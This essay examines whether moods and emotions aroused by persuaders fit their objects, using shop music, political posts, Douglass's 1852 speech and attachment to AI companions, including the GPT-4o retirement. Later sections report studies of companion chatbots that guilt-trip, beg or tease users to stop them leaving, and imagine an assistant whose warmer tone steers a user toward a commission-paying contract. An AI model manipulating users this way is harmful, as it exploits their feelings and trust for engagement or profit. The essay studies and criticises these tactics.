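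In *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods*, Mitchell (2019) holds that a mood is about a person's total environment and that some moods are appropriate responses to it. In a student essay, *Can Non-Intentional Moods Be Rational?*, Kos (2024) illustrates this with a man whose relationship has just ended. He has lost his plans as well as his partner, so despair may suit his situation. Kos objects that a cold can put you in a sad mood, and that this mood seems appropriate even if your family is healthy and your prospects are as good as ever. Mitchell could reply that this sadness is an emotion about the cold rather than a mood.

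If such a view is right, Frank's good mood fits if his life is going well, but not if his wife has just left him. This doesn't help us judge the shop, which plays the same music to happy and miserable customers. Frank's marriage also doesn't affect what a sofa is worth. We could fault the music for arousing a feeling irrelevant to the choice, but we would then have to fault every cheerful shop assistant too.

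Tappolet's view works better with the fit test. She thinks a mood is an experience of what is likely, so being anxious means feeling that something or other may well turn out to be fearsome. Suppose the burglar alarm seller drops the masked intruder from his advert and plays low strings over footage of an empty street. If the strings make viewers feel that something bad is likely to happen there, we can check that feeling against the burglary rate.

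Grzankowski and Textor doubt that all moods work like this. Nostalgia concerns the past, not what is likely. Someone with nothing to do all day and nobody to see can wake up in a foul mood after a bad night without feeling that anything annoying is likely to happen.

Mendelovici (2013) argues in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions* that emotions and some moods represent things as having special affective properties, which nothing actually has. Other moods, on her view, represent such a property without attaching it to any object. If she is right and fit is accuracy, gloom never fits, but neither does fear of a charging bull. To avoid that result, we would need another way to explain why the bull merits fear and a puppy doesn't, such as Naar's idea that fit concerns which responses an object supports.

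### Moods as dispositions

Grzankowski and Textor argue that a mood is a temporary disposition to have emotions, and that it is a mistake to look for its object. Someone who is angry with everyone at a meeting, or even with people in general, is simply angry, and the wider object doesn't turn his anger into a mood. Their example of a mood is John, who has drunk a lot of champagne and finds everything funny. His mood makes him ready to laugh at almost anything, but it isn't about everything, just as superglue isn't about the things it sticks to.

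Tappolet objects that moods feel like something, whereas a disposition to have feelings does not. Grzankowski and Textor agree that some such dispositions feel like nothing, but see no good argument that all of them must.

On this view, gloom can't be mistaken, though the emotions it leads to can be. If John laughs at a feeble joke, his amusement doesn't fit. If Frank's good mood makes him admire an ordinary sofa, his admiration doesn't fit either. So we can still test for fit, but we have to look at the sofa rather than the music. We can also criticise the shop for creating the mood, much as we would criticise someone for tampering with scales before anyone used them.

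A mood can be harder to correct than a single emotion. Grzankowski and Textor, following Alexander Shand, an early writer on moods, point out that an ill-tempered man looks for things to be angry about. If you convince him that his dinner is good, he will find fault with something else. Likewise, if a friend shows Frank that the sofa has flimsy arms, he may be drawn to the one next to it instead.

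Kos argues that even a mood without an object can be appropriate, and draws on Tatyana Kostochka's suggestion that such a mood is appropriate when rationally formed beliefs cause it. For example, Martin is dejected after a physics exam until he learns that the best student in the class gave the same answers, which cheers him up. Frank's mood doesn't come from anything he has learned, but neither does the good mood people get from a decent breakfast, and we don't usually think anything is wrong with that.

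Kos adds that a mood can be rational because it helps someone reach his goals, as when a good mood gets a student out of bed and to a lecture. But this kind of rationality is a matter of usefulness rather than fit.

### Do moods leak into judgments?

Shops have reason to care what music they play because moods can affect what people choose. The best-known evidence that moods have an effect comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In the first of its two experiments, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, vividly described a happy or sad event from their lives, and then rated their overall satisfaction with life. The researchers told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Students who had described a sad event generally rated their lives lower, but not if they could blame the room for how they felt.

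In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer began by asking about the weather.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, explain that people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a mood they are already in for a reaction to the thing. They are less likely to make this mistake with an emotion, because an angry person usually knows what he is angry about. If this is right, Frank can mistake his mood for a reaction to a sofa because the mood has no object.

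But the weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, calculates that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it. In an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, the weather had practically no effect. Richard Lucas and a colleague found no effect among a million Americans either, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the time of year.

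One explanation is that the weather hardly affects people's moods. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 10 million Facebook users in which rain reduced positive posts and increased negative ones by about 1% each. For this reason, Simonsohn says the failed replications don't refute the theory about moods. But nine replications, with 118 to 401 participants each, tested the effect of mood on life satisfaction more directly. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

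A more recent study seems to support the theory. In *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (2020), O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues phoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. They first asked 114 of them how the pandemic was making them feel. These patients rated their satisfaction with life about one point higher out of ten than the others did, perhaps because they could now blame the pandemic for their low mood. However, they also rated their happiness at that moment 0.64 points higher. The question may therefore have cheered them up, perhaps because they had been shut in for seven weeks and hadn't expected anyone to ask.

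None of these experiments set a mood with music or a voice, and none asked anyone to buy anything. People know their own lives much better than Frank knows the sofa, so a mood might affect his judgment more than it affected theirs. On the other hand, he can check the sofa's price and measure its width, which might limit the effect. The 2026 experiments that compared AI systems with debaters and canvassers used text, so they didn't test what a warm synthetic voice would add. A shop may be at fault for trying to cloud its customers' judgment with music even if the music has no effect.

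### What to ask instead

If a mood can't fit anything, we might judge whether setting it is manipulative by asking whether it distorts how the options look, whether the target would mind if he noticed the influence, or whether people expect such influence in that setting.

At a funeral, the organist plays a slow piece and the mourners become sombre. A few days earlier, the undertaker played the same piece softly while the widow, Vera, chose a coffin from his catalogue, because he had noticed that people spend more when it is playing.

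The third place is Maya's kitchen, where she asks a voice assistant to compare two broadband contracts. Every fact it gives her is true. It might describe both contracts in the same warm voice, or it might describe one warmly and the other flatly because the first company pays a commission.

| Case | Does the mood distort how the options look? | Would the target mind on noticing? | Do people expect it there? |
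|---|---|---|---|
| Piano music in Frank's shop | Possibly | Perhaps a little | Yes |
| Organ music at the funeral | No, since nobody is choosing anything | No | Yes |
| The same music while Vera chooses a coffin | Quite possibly | Very likely | Yes |
| Assistant equally warm about both contracts | Not when she compares them | Probably not | Yes |
| Assistant warmer about one contract | Yes, if the tone affects her | Yes | No |

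Judging a mood by whether people expect it gives the wrong result for the undertaker. Everyone expects soft music at an undertaker's, so by this standard he can use it to sell Vera the most expensive coffin. Unlike the poker players, she hasn't agreed to a game in which people bluff. What people expect also depends on what businesses already do. If every assistant began to sound warmer about whoever paid the most, people would come to expect it, but it would be no fairer to Maya.

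Whether the target would mind is a better guide, since Vera would probably be hurt to learn why the music was on. But people don't always mind an influence that harms them. Frank might say that he likes the piano and doesn't object to shops playing it, and still have paid £600 too much. He might also wrongly think that it has no effect on him.

Noticing the music might not protect Frank. In the 1983 experiments, drawing people's attention to the source of a mood changed their judgments only when the mood was bad, and shops generally want their customers to be in a good mood. If those results are reliable, a sign saying "We play this music to help you relax and spend more" might be honest without helping Frank to judge the sofa any better.

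Distortion is closest to what the fit test was meant to detect, but we can only identify it by comparing Frank's view of the sofa with some other view. We can't use the view he would have in no mood at all, because people are nearly always in some mood. If the shop turned the music off, he might find the silence awkward and leave without looking properly at anything.

A more sensible question is whether Frank would make the same choice in the various moods he will be in when he has to live with it. He will sit on the sofa on wet Monday evenings after bad days at work. If he would think it worth £1,800 then, the piano music has probably done him no harm. Vera won't see the coffin again, but we could ask what she would choose at her kitchen table with her sister.

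This question also explains why the music at the funeral is harmless. Suppose one mourner has been worrying about whether he parked on a yellow line. The organ makes him sombre, and he starts to think about his friend, whom he will miss. His sadness has an object and fits it. The mood helps him feel a fitting emotion, as the vivid description of the famine did.

Distortion is easier to detect in the voice assistant, because the company can swap the voices. It could describe the first contract warmly to half its customers and the second warmly to the other half, and otherwise tell them the same things. If more people choose whichever contract gets the warm voice, the tone is changing their choices although it has no bearing on how good the contracts are.

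Swapping the voices won't show what happens when the assistant is equally warm about both contracts. Maya might feel so comfortable that she signs one of them when she would have done better to keep her current contract. To test for this, the company would also have to try a plainer voice and see how many people decide not to switch.

She might also take the warmth as a sign that the assistant is on her side. Unlike a mood, her trust has an object, so we can ask whether the assistant deserves it. If the assistant recommends whichever contract earns the company the most commission, her trust doesn't fit.

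## Who can say whether political outrage or fear fits when people disagree?

On a cold day, a city council sends police to clear thirty tents from a park. It has offered everyone sleeping there a bed in a hostel eight miles away, and most have refused. Grace posts a video of an old man watching a refuse lorry crush his tent, because she wants people to be outraged at the council. Victor posts a photograph of a syringe under the swings. He wants people to be outraged that the council let the camp stay for a year, and afraid that the tents will come back.

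The video and the photograph are both genuine. Grace's supporters think Victor is manipulating people, and his supporters think the same of her. To use the fit test to decide who is right, we would have to know whether outrage at the council fits, and the city is divided about that.

Grace and Victor might disagree about the facts. Grace has heard that the hostel was full and Victor has heard that it had empty beds, and either of them could ring the hostel and ask. They might also disagree about the values that make something an outrage. Suppose they both know that the hostel had beds but didn't allow dogs, and that the old man has a dog. Grace thinks a council shouldn't destroy a man's shelter unless it offers him one he can reasonably accept. Victor thinks nobody has a right to live in a public park, so the council owed the man nothing more. Finally, they might agree that the council behaved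 badly but disagree about how much anger that deserves, with Grace furious and Victor only irritated.

A small disagreement about how strong an emotion should be isn't a problem if a range of strengths can fit. A large one usually comes from different views of the facts or values involved. Victor may be only irritated because he thinks the tent was cheap to replace, which is a matter of fact, or because he thinks the man brought this on himself, which is partly a matter of values.

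Manolescu (2006) explains in *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation* that Brinton divides an emotional appeal into a factual premise, which describes the circumstances, and an evaluative premise, which is that such circumstances ought to lead to a certain emotion. Grace's video supports her factual premise, that the council crushed the old man's tent, but does much less to support her evaluative premise.

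Disagreements about whether fear fits can also be impossible to settle, even though they may seem purely factual. Noggle discusses a television advert from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers until a nuclear bomb explodes. The voiceover hints that Barry Goldwater, Lyndon Johnson's opponent, would probably start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear, although people often cite it as a classic case of manipulation. Whether the fear fitted depends on how dangerous Goldwater would have been as president, which nobody could find out because he lost.

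### What really matters to the person

Szanto and Tietjen argue in *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions* (2025) that people who share a political emotion also want others to recognise it. If Victor were afraid of spiders, his neighbours could ignore it. But when he and other parents are afraid of the camp, they want everybody to accept that their fear is appropriate and to consider it when deciding what to do about the park.

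Some political emotions depend on moral values more than others. We can't judge whether anger fits without some view of what is wrong, but hope depends more on probability. The hope that all racial injustice in the world will end within a year doesn't fit, whatever our morals. Fear can depend mainly on either values or probability. A nationalist who believes that his country has a fixed and essential identity may fear that immigrants will destroy it. Someone who values a multicultural society rejects his ideal, and therefore also his fear. The two could agree about how many immigrants will arrive and still disagree about whether this is a threat.

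Szanto and Tietjen suggest asking whether an emotion reflects what really matters to the person who feels it, rather than trying to settle who is right. They call this focus-fittingness. For example, a student might despise her professor for showing off. Her contempt is focus-fitting if humility really matters to her, but not if she really cares about academic success and her contempt covers up envy.

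This lets us criticise people's emotions without imposing our own values. For example, Victor's followers say they are outraged because they care about children's safety. But if they shrugged when the council left broken glass around the same swings for months, perhaps they really care about not having to see poor people in the park.

But the nationalist passes this test as long as he really cares about national identity. The test can detect self-deception and insincerity, but not mistaken values, so it can't tell us whether an object merits an emotion. Somebody also has to decide what really matters to Victor's followers, a difficulty Szanto and Tietjen raise themselves. People are quick to assume that their opponents' stated concerns hide worse ones.

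Another of their standards is more useful here because it often depends on facts. An emotion can be directed at the wrong people, as when people blame refugees for damage that spending cuts did to the welfare system. It can also be directed at too many people or too few. A woman angry at a colleague's sexism might become angry at all men, or only at the colleague and not at the institution that tolerates him. Victor's photograph may make people angry with everyone in the camp when one person dropped the syringe. Grace's video may make them angry with the officer who lifted the tent but not with the council that sent him. Victor and Grace could both correct these mistakes without changing their politics.

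The same standard applies to a 1988 presidential election advert about Willie Horton, which Noggle also mentions. Horton was a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on temporary release from prison in Massachusetts, where the candidate Michael Dukakis was governor. His crimes were real, but to know how much fear the release programme merited, voters would have needed to know how many other prisoners it released and what they did.

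Szanto and Tietjen also ask whether people who feel an emotion on behalf of a group have the connection to it they think they have. A white middle-class man may rightly be angry about racism, but he is mistaken if he thinks this anger shows him what it is like to be a victim of it. Finally, they ask whether an emotion is compatible with politics. People who think politics should aim at consensus tend to reject anger. The German theorist Carl Schmitt saw politics as a conflict between enemies, and on that view even hatred can be legitimate. A position in between allows anger at opponents but not a wish to get rid of them. So people who disagree about whether an emotion is politically legitimate may also disagree about what politics is.

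### Anger that makes things worse

Suppose some people from the camp are so angry that they block the road outside the town hall. The public turns against them, and a newspaper columnist tells them to calm down because their anger is harming their cause.

In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan defends black people's anger at racial injustice against the criticism that it is counterproductive. As Szanto and Tietjen summarise the criticism, this anger provokes more racist violence in a racist society. Srinivasan replies that the anger may still be apt, meaning that it fits. If so, victims of racial injustice face a dilemma. They can feel the anger that the injustice merits and make their situation worse, or suppress it and fail to appreciate the injustice. She thinks that having to make this choice is itself an injustice, which she calls "affective injustice".

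The hiker's fear of the bear may also fit and still harm her, but nobody is using that fear to argue that the bear is harmless. The columnist may be making that kind of argument about the protesters' anger. If he means only that blocking the road will lose them support, his advice is honest and may be good. But if he uses the bad consequences of their anger to suggest that the council did them no wrong, he is trying to weaken an emotion that may fit, like the charming letting agent who calms Jones down.

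Srinivasan's argument doesn't establish whose anger is apt, so Victor can also use it to say that he is right to be angry with the council even if his anger loses him the next election. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds her argument persuasive but notes that we need an independent theory of morality to judge whether anger is a fitting response to a moral violation.

The reason someone is angry may matter as well. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) reads Srinivasan as holding that counterproductive anger is apt only if the person's own reason for it matches the fact that justifies it, and argues that this condition is wrong. Suppose Grace is right about what the council owed the old man, but the old man is furious only because an officer was rude to him. His anger at the council isn't apt under this condition, but without it his anger may be apt even though he hasn't identified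 the wrong that justifies it. A persuader who accepts the condition has to care about which reasons an appeal gives people, not just whether it makes them angry at the right target.

### Frederick Douglass on the Fourth of July

Disagreement about whether outrage fits doesn't show that there is no right answer. In 1852, many Americans would have denied that slavery was an outrage, and they were wrong.

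On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass spoke to 500 or 600 people in Rochester, New York, at the invitation of an anti-slavery society. Speakers on the Fourth of July usually praised American ideals, but Douglass described the holiday as it looked to a slave, for whom the celebration was a sham and the shouts of liberty and equality were "hollow mockery".

Manolescu shows how a follower of Brinton could set out Douglass's appeal as an argument. The premises are the contrasts between what Americans said and what slaves saw, and the conclusion is that the audience ought to feel shame or indignation. She agrees that the reasons behind an emotion and its proportion matter, but adds that an appeal should also suit the rest of the argument, the occasion and the audience's expectations. Douglass had announced that he would use the severest language he could, and he was speaking to abolitionists at a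 ceremony where people expected strong feeling. She concludes that his appeal was reasonable and not manipulative.

When Manolescu says that an emotional appeal "fits", she means that it suits the speech and the occasion, not that its object deserves the emotion. An appeal can meet either condition without the other. If Victor's supporters hold a rally and expect a furious speech about the camp, a furious speech suits the occasion whether or not their fury is deserved. If Douglass had given his speech at a slaveholders' dinner, it would have defied everyone's expectations, but the shame would have been at least as deserved.

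His speech also suggests a way to deal with disagreements about values. Douglass measured America against ideals that his listeners already professed, including liberty, the Constitution and the Bible. He also pointed out that laws forbade teaching slaves to read and write but not teaching animals, so the lawmakers knew that slaves were human. Listeners who had celebrated liberty the day before would find it hard to reject his conclusion without giving up that ideal.

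Grace could try something similar. If Victor's followers often say that the council should leave people's property alone, she can ask them why the council was free to crush a tent. This wouldn't work on everyone. An American who believed that liberty was only for white people could have listened to Douglass without feeling inconsistent. He would still have been wrong about slavery, but Douglass would have needed a different argument to show him why.

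### Asking a panel

If no single judge is neutral, we could ask many people. Chen and Eger (2026) did this in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* to find out what people mean when they call an emotional appeal justified.

The arguments in the dataset came from 2025 UK Parliament debates about Ukraine, the Middle East and migration, and from Wikipedia material on topics such as animal testing. Each argument came with a passage of context, such as a study's findings. Language models produced more versions by making neutral arguments emotional or by changing the passages, for example to make a source less reliable or the harm less severe. This produced 1,176 pairs of an argument and a passage.

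Chen and Eger recruited 295 native English speakers with degrees, all from the UK or the US, and had five of them judge each pair. The raters identified the main emotion that the argument was meant to arouse and how strong the appeal was. They then rated:

- how far the passage logically supported the argument, from −3 to 3
- how well the kind of emotion fitted the situation, from 1 to 5
- how well the strength of the appeal matched the severity of the situation, from 1 to 5
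- how acceptable the appeal was by social and cultural norms, from 1 to 5
- how justified the appeal was overall, from 1 to 5.

The raters didn't agree much. Chen and Eger kept only the three people in each group of five whose overall ratings were most in line with the others'. Even then, all three gave the same overall rating to just 13% of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.33 on overall justification and 0.24 on whether the kind of emotion fitted. Chen and Eger note that earlier research on emotional arguments found similar levels of agreement.

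We can't tell whether the raters split along political lines, because each rated at most 20 pairs, which Chen and Eger think is too few to study individual tendencies. Dropping the two people who agreed least with the rest is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it can also remove people who thought carefully and disagreed with the majority. If someone had polled white Americans about slavery in 1852 and done the same, they might have dropped the people who shared Douglass's indignation.

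The table shows how strongly each rating was associated with overall justification when the other three stayed the same.

| Emotion | Social acceptability | Proportionate strength | Right kind of emotion | Logical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emotions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Anger | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Guilt | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

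Some of this pattern comes from the instructions, which told raters to base their overall judgment on acceptability, proportion and the kind of emotion. Logical support wasn't on that list, which may be one reason it mattered so little. Chen and Eger add that logical support varied little, since most passages supported the argument.

The instructions don't explain why raters judged anger and guilt differently. Raters judged appeals to guilt mainly by whether their strength matched the evidence, perhaps because, as Chen and Eger suggest, people want proof of responsibility before they accept blame. They judged appeals to anger mainly by whether the anger was socially acceptable. So if Grace and Victor asked a panel whether outrage at the council was justified, they might mostly learn which outrage its members found socially acceptable. However, under the instructions, raters also had to consider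 whether the emotion had a socially appropriate target and whether it was excessive or unfair, so "acceptable" may include some judgment of fit.

Two examples from the parliamentary debates are more encouraging. In both, the passage described lifeboat crews rescuing children with petrol burns and people too frozen to walk. An argument that illegal migration would threaten the security of every town and city in the country got the lowest overall rating, 1, while an argument for stopping these dangerous crossings got 4. The raters labelled both as appeals to fear, but the passage is evidence of danger to the people in the boats, not from them. A rater could see this regardless of her views on immigration.

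The ratings of two other examples are harder to explain. The passage said that a peace plan would allow at least 600 aid trucks a day into Gaza. An argument about mothers who couldn't find food for their children got an overall rating of 2, and a demand to do whatever it takes to stop people starving got 5. Both appealed to pity for the same people on the same evidence, so the difference may be due to who rated them.

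The stronger of these two appeals got the higher rating, which was not unusual. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments with the same context but appeals of different strength, and the stronger appeal got a lower rating in only 21% of them. This suggests that people don't object to strong emotion in itself. But most of the passages supported the arguments, and many were about war, so few of the strong appeals may have been excessive.

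Chen and Eger also tested whether two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, could predict the panel's ratings. Each model repeatedly revised its instructions using most of the data, then rated pairs it hadn't seen. On overall justification, the correlations with the panel's ratings were 0.31 and 0.35, respectively, where 1 would mean the model ranked the appeals in the same order as the panel. GPT-5.4-mini's lowest correlation was 0.14, on social acceptability.

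These correlations are weak, but the human raters' overall ratings correlated with each other at only 0.39 on average. The models had a slightly easier task because they were predicting the panel's combined verdict rather than one person's rating. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and a larger one might do better. But if people disagree this much, even a perfect prediction of the panel's verdict would only give a majority view. Chen and Eger say that the ratings show what people perceive as justified, not objective truth.

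### Stating the value openly

Much of the test doesn't depend on the politics of whoever applies it. People with opposite politics can check whether the hostel had beds, who dropped the syringe, and whether the evidence is about the people an appeal makes us afraid of. But they have to use their own values to decide what a city owes a man with a dog. Jurors also have to use their own values to decide whether someone used reasonable force against a burglar, yet we still ask them to decide, and we think some answers are better than others.

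Whether we need an answer also depends on what we are deciding. If Grace and Victor are both sincere, we needn't blame either of them for manipulation, whoever is right about the council. A regulator deciding whether to take down their posts is in a harder position. She could judge the flood insurance advert by checking whether the town was on a hill, but to rule that outrage at the council doesn't fit, she would have to take sides in the city's main political argument. She would do better to act only on false claims and misdirected blame, even if this leaves up some appeals that arouse unfitting anger.

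Persuaders can help by stating the value judgments behind their appeals. According to Chen and Eger, the argumentation theorists Fabrizio Macagno and Douglas Walton hold that emotive language can reasonably support arguments about values if it is open to critical questioning. Grace could write under her video, "I don't think a council should destroy anyone's shelter unless it offers a place they can actually use." A viewer who disagrees then knows what to question. By contrast, Victor's caption, "Your council put addicts before your children," presents a judgment about how to weigh two groups' interests as if it were a report of what the council did, so a reader may get angry without noticing the judgment.

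Douglass's speech meets this requirement, even though he refused to argue that slavery was wrong. He said that arguing the point would make him ridiculous and insult his audience's understanding. It would be outrageous to require a man who had escaped from slavery to treat his own right to freedom as an open question. But a speaker can state a premise openly without doubting it. Douglass made his belief clear, and listeners who disagreed knew exactly what they would have to deny.

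The sincere racist who frightens his neighbour could also meet the requirement by saying openly that he thinks people of the new family's race are dangerous. This wouldn't make the fear fitting, but it would give the neighbour a claim he can reject. A neighbour who would have been swayed by hints about strange cars and late-night visitors may be repelled when he hears the belief behind them.

A caption is also less vivid than a video. Viewers may already be furious when they read what Grace thinks councils owe people, and her premise may then seem more obvious than it would have before they watched. She can't entirely prevent this, but she could put the sentence before the video. She could also mention the hostel, so that viewers who think the council's offer was good enough learn about it from her.

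## Can guilt, loyalty or attachment toward an AI system fit?

Grace and Victor disagree about what the council owed the old man, but neither doubts that a council can wrong him. When someone feels guilty toward a chatbot, people may disagree about whether the chatbot is someone who can be wronged.

Theo has spent most evenings since his divorce two years ago talking to Juno, a character in a companion app. Juno's replies mention his sister by name and ask how his interview went. One night he types that he is going to bed, and the reply says how lonely it gets when he leaves. He feels guilty and stays for another half hour.

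Guilt is only one of the things Theo might feel about Juno, and each has its own conditions.

| Emotion | It fits only if | Toward Juno, if Juno has no interests |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Theo has wronged someone | Doesn't fit |
| Loyalty | A relationship gives someone a claim on him | Hard to see whose claim it would be |
| Gratitude | Someone has helped him out of goodwill | May fit toward the designers |
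| Attachment | Juno has the value he sees in it | Can fit |
| Grief | He has lost something he valued | Can fit if the app closes |

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, explain the first row by comparing a cat with a car. A cat matters for its own sake, so we owe it good treatment. We may also have a duty to look after a car, but we owe that to its owner. Schwitzgebel and Sebo assume that anything with both sentience (the capacity for pleasure and pain) and agency (the ability to act on its desires) has the cat's kind of moral status. If Juno has neither, Theo can't wrong it, just as he can't wrong a car, though he might wrong his sister by cancelling her visits so he can talk to Juno.

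Moral status wouldn't be enough to make Theo's guilt fit, because going to bed doesn't normally wrong anyone. A human friend who sent him the same message every night would be asking for guilt he didn't deserve. The message also describes a harm that probably can't happen, because a typical language model computes nothing for Theo between his messages, so Juno wouldn't experience a long night.

Loyalty doesn't require an object with feelings, since people are loyal to football clubs. But a club has players and other supporters, and a fan who stops going to matches lets them down. If Theo moves to an app he likes better, it is hard to say whom he lets down.

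Suppose Theo has stopped drinking, and his conversations with Juno helped. He has good reason to be glad of them. Gratitude, though, responds to goodwill, which is why Ana's gratitude to Gordon depended on his motives. If Juno's designer wanted lonely people to sleep better, Theo's gratitude to her fits even if she has never heard of him. His gratitude to Juno fits only if something in Juno cares how he is. This matters if the app asks him to buy an upgrade in return for all that Juno has done for him, because Juno may have no goodwill toward him to repay.

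Grief is different because it can fit the loss of an object, such as a broken mug. When a person dies, we grieve partly for our own loss and partly for hers. If the app closes, Theo can fittingly grieve for his evening conversations and the only place where he talked about the divorce. Whether he should also feel sorry for Juno depends on whether Juno had anything to lose.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo think it can be healthy to mourn an AI companion as one mourns a character in a film or video game. But they think ordinary attitudes should return afterwards, so if the companion has the moral status of a toaster, the user's feelings the next day should reflect that. This seems a little too strict. Unlike a film character, Juno asked Theo about his interview, and his evenings will still be empty the next day. He should remember what Juno was, but he can still miss the conversations for months.

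### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

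In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for things like work. One user, who called the model Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.

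These posts come from a small, vocal group. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, and she notes that people may exaggerate grief when they write for an audience. Wu used another OpenAI model to classify the posts. Still, there is little reason to doubt that many of these people were grieving.

Whether users lost anything when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o depends on what they were attached to. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, Rui was inseparable from the way GPT-4o responded, so giving GPT-5 the same name and memories wouldn't have saved him. Lai also cites research by Jaime Banks showing that some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions on other services when it closed. If a companion is a personality that can move between services, its user may have lost only the app.

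GPT-4o didn't disappear completely either. According to Wu, OpenAI stopped offering developers the version closest to the one ChatGPT users knew on 17 February, but kept a version from November 2024 available to them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were making their own replacements. If one of these were just as good, its user would have less to grieve about.

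Whether the attachment fitted in the first place may also depend on what the user valued in GPT-4o. The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. Someone who valued GPT-4o as pleasant company late at night was probably right about it, but someone who valued it for seeing merit in his business plan when nobody else did may have been attached to good judgement it didn't have.

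Many posts accused OpenAI of cruelty. If this meant cruelty to the model, the accusation fits only if the model could suffer or had an interest in continuing. OpenAI had encouraged people to think of the model as dying by asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. The accusation could also mean cruelty to users, which people can debate without knowing anything about the model's inner life. Some users complained that they had no notice in 2025, and OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026.

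### What happens when users say goodbye

Messages like the one that kept Theo up are common. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations with each app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none.

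Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or spoke as though the user needed permission to go. These replies came after only four exchanges. The users had hardly had time to owe the chatbot anything, even if two years with Juno might call for some guilt or loyalty.

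The researchers then tested whether such replies work, using Jessie, a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
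|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14-fold. This must refer to the number of messages, although the increase calculated from the averages in the table is closer to 16-fold.

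Participants also rated how they had felt, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, often to complain. Some people wrote back out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back. The participant was courteous in 43% of them, in one case offering to come back after eight in the evening, and repeated that they were leaving in 75%.

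Curiosity fits when there is something worth finding out. The most effective reply made people curious about one more thing Jessie supposedly had to tell them, but that message didn't exist yet, because the model would write it only when the participant asked.

The participants' anger at Jessie seems misplaced for a different reason. Schwitzgebel and Sebo point out that you can be frustrated with a baby who spills juice on your rug, but it makes no sense to resent the baby, who can't yet reason about right and wrong. Resenting Jessie seems to make just as little sense. Resenting the people responsible for the reply may well fit, but participants complained to Jessie.

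The result about guilt doesn't show that Theo's reaction is unusual. Participants had known Jessie for a quarter of an hour and were being paid, whereas he has had two years. It also doesn't excuse the apps. By Noggle's persuader-relative standard, a company that writes a line about loneliness while believing that its chatbot can't be lonely acts manipulatively, even if nobody feels guilty. (If nobody wrote the line, and a system merely selected it because it keeps people talking, the company is in the same position as Priya.)

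Users' complaints won't necessarily identify the worst messages. When 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, their average intention to stop using such an app was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the begging and 43 after the "one more thing" reply. Readers still rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. A company that wanted only to avoid losing customers would therefore drop the replies that use guilt but keep those that use curiosity.

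### A robot that would be happy

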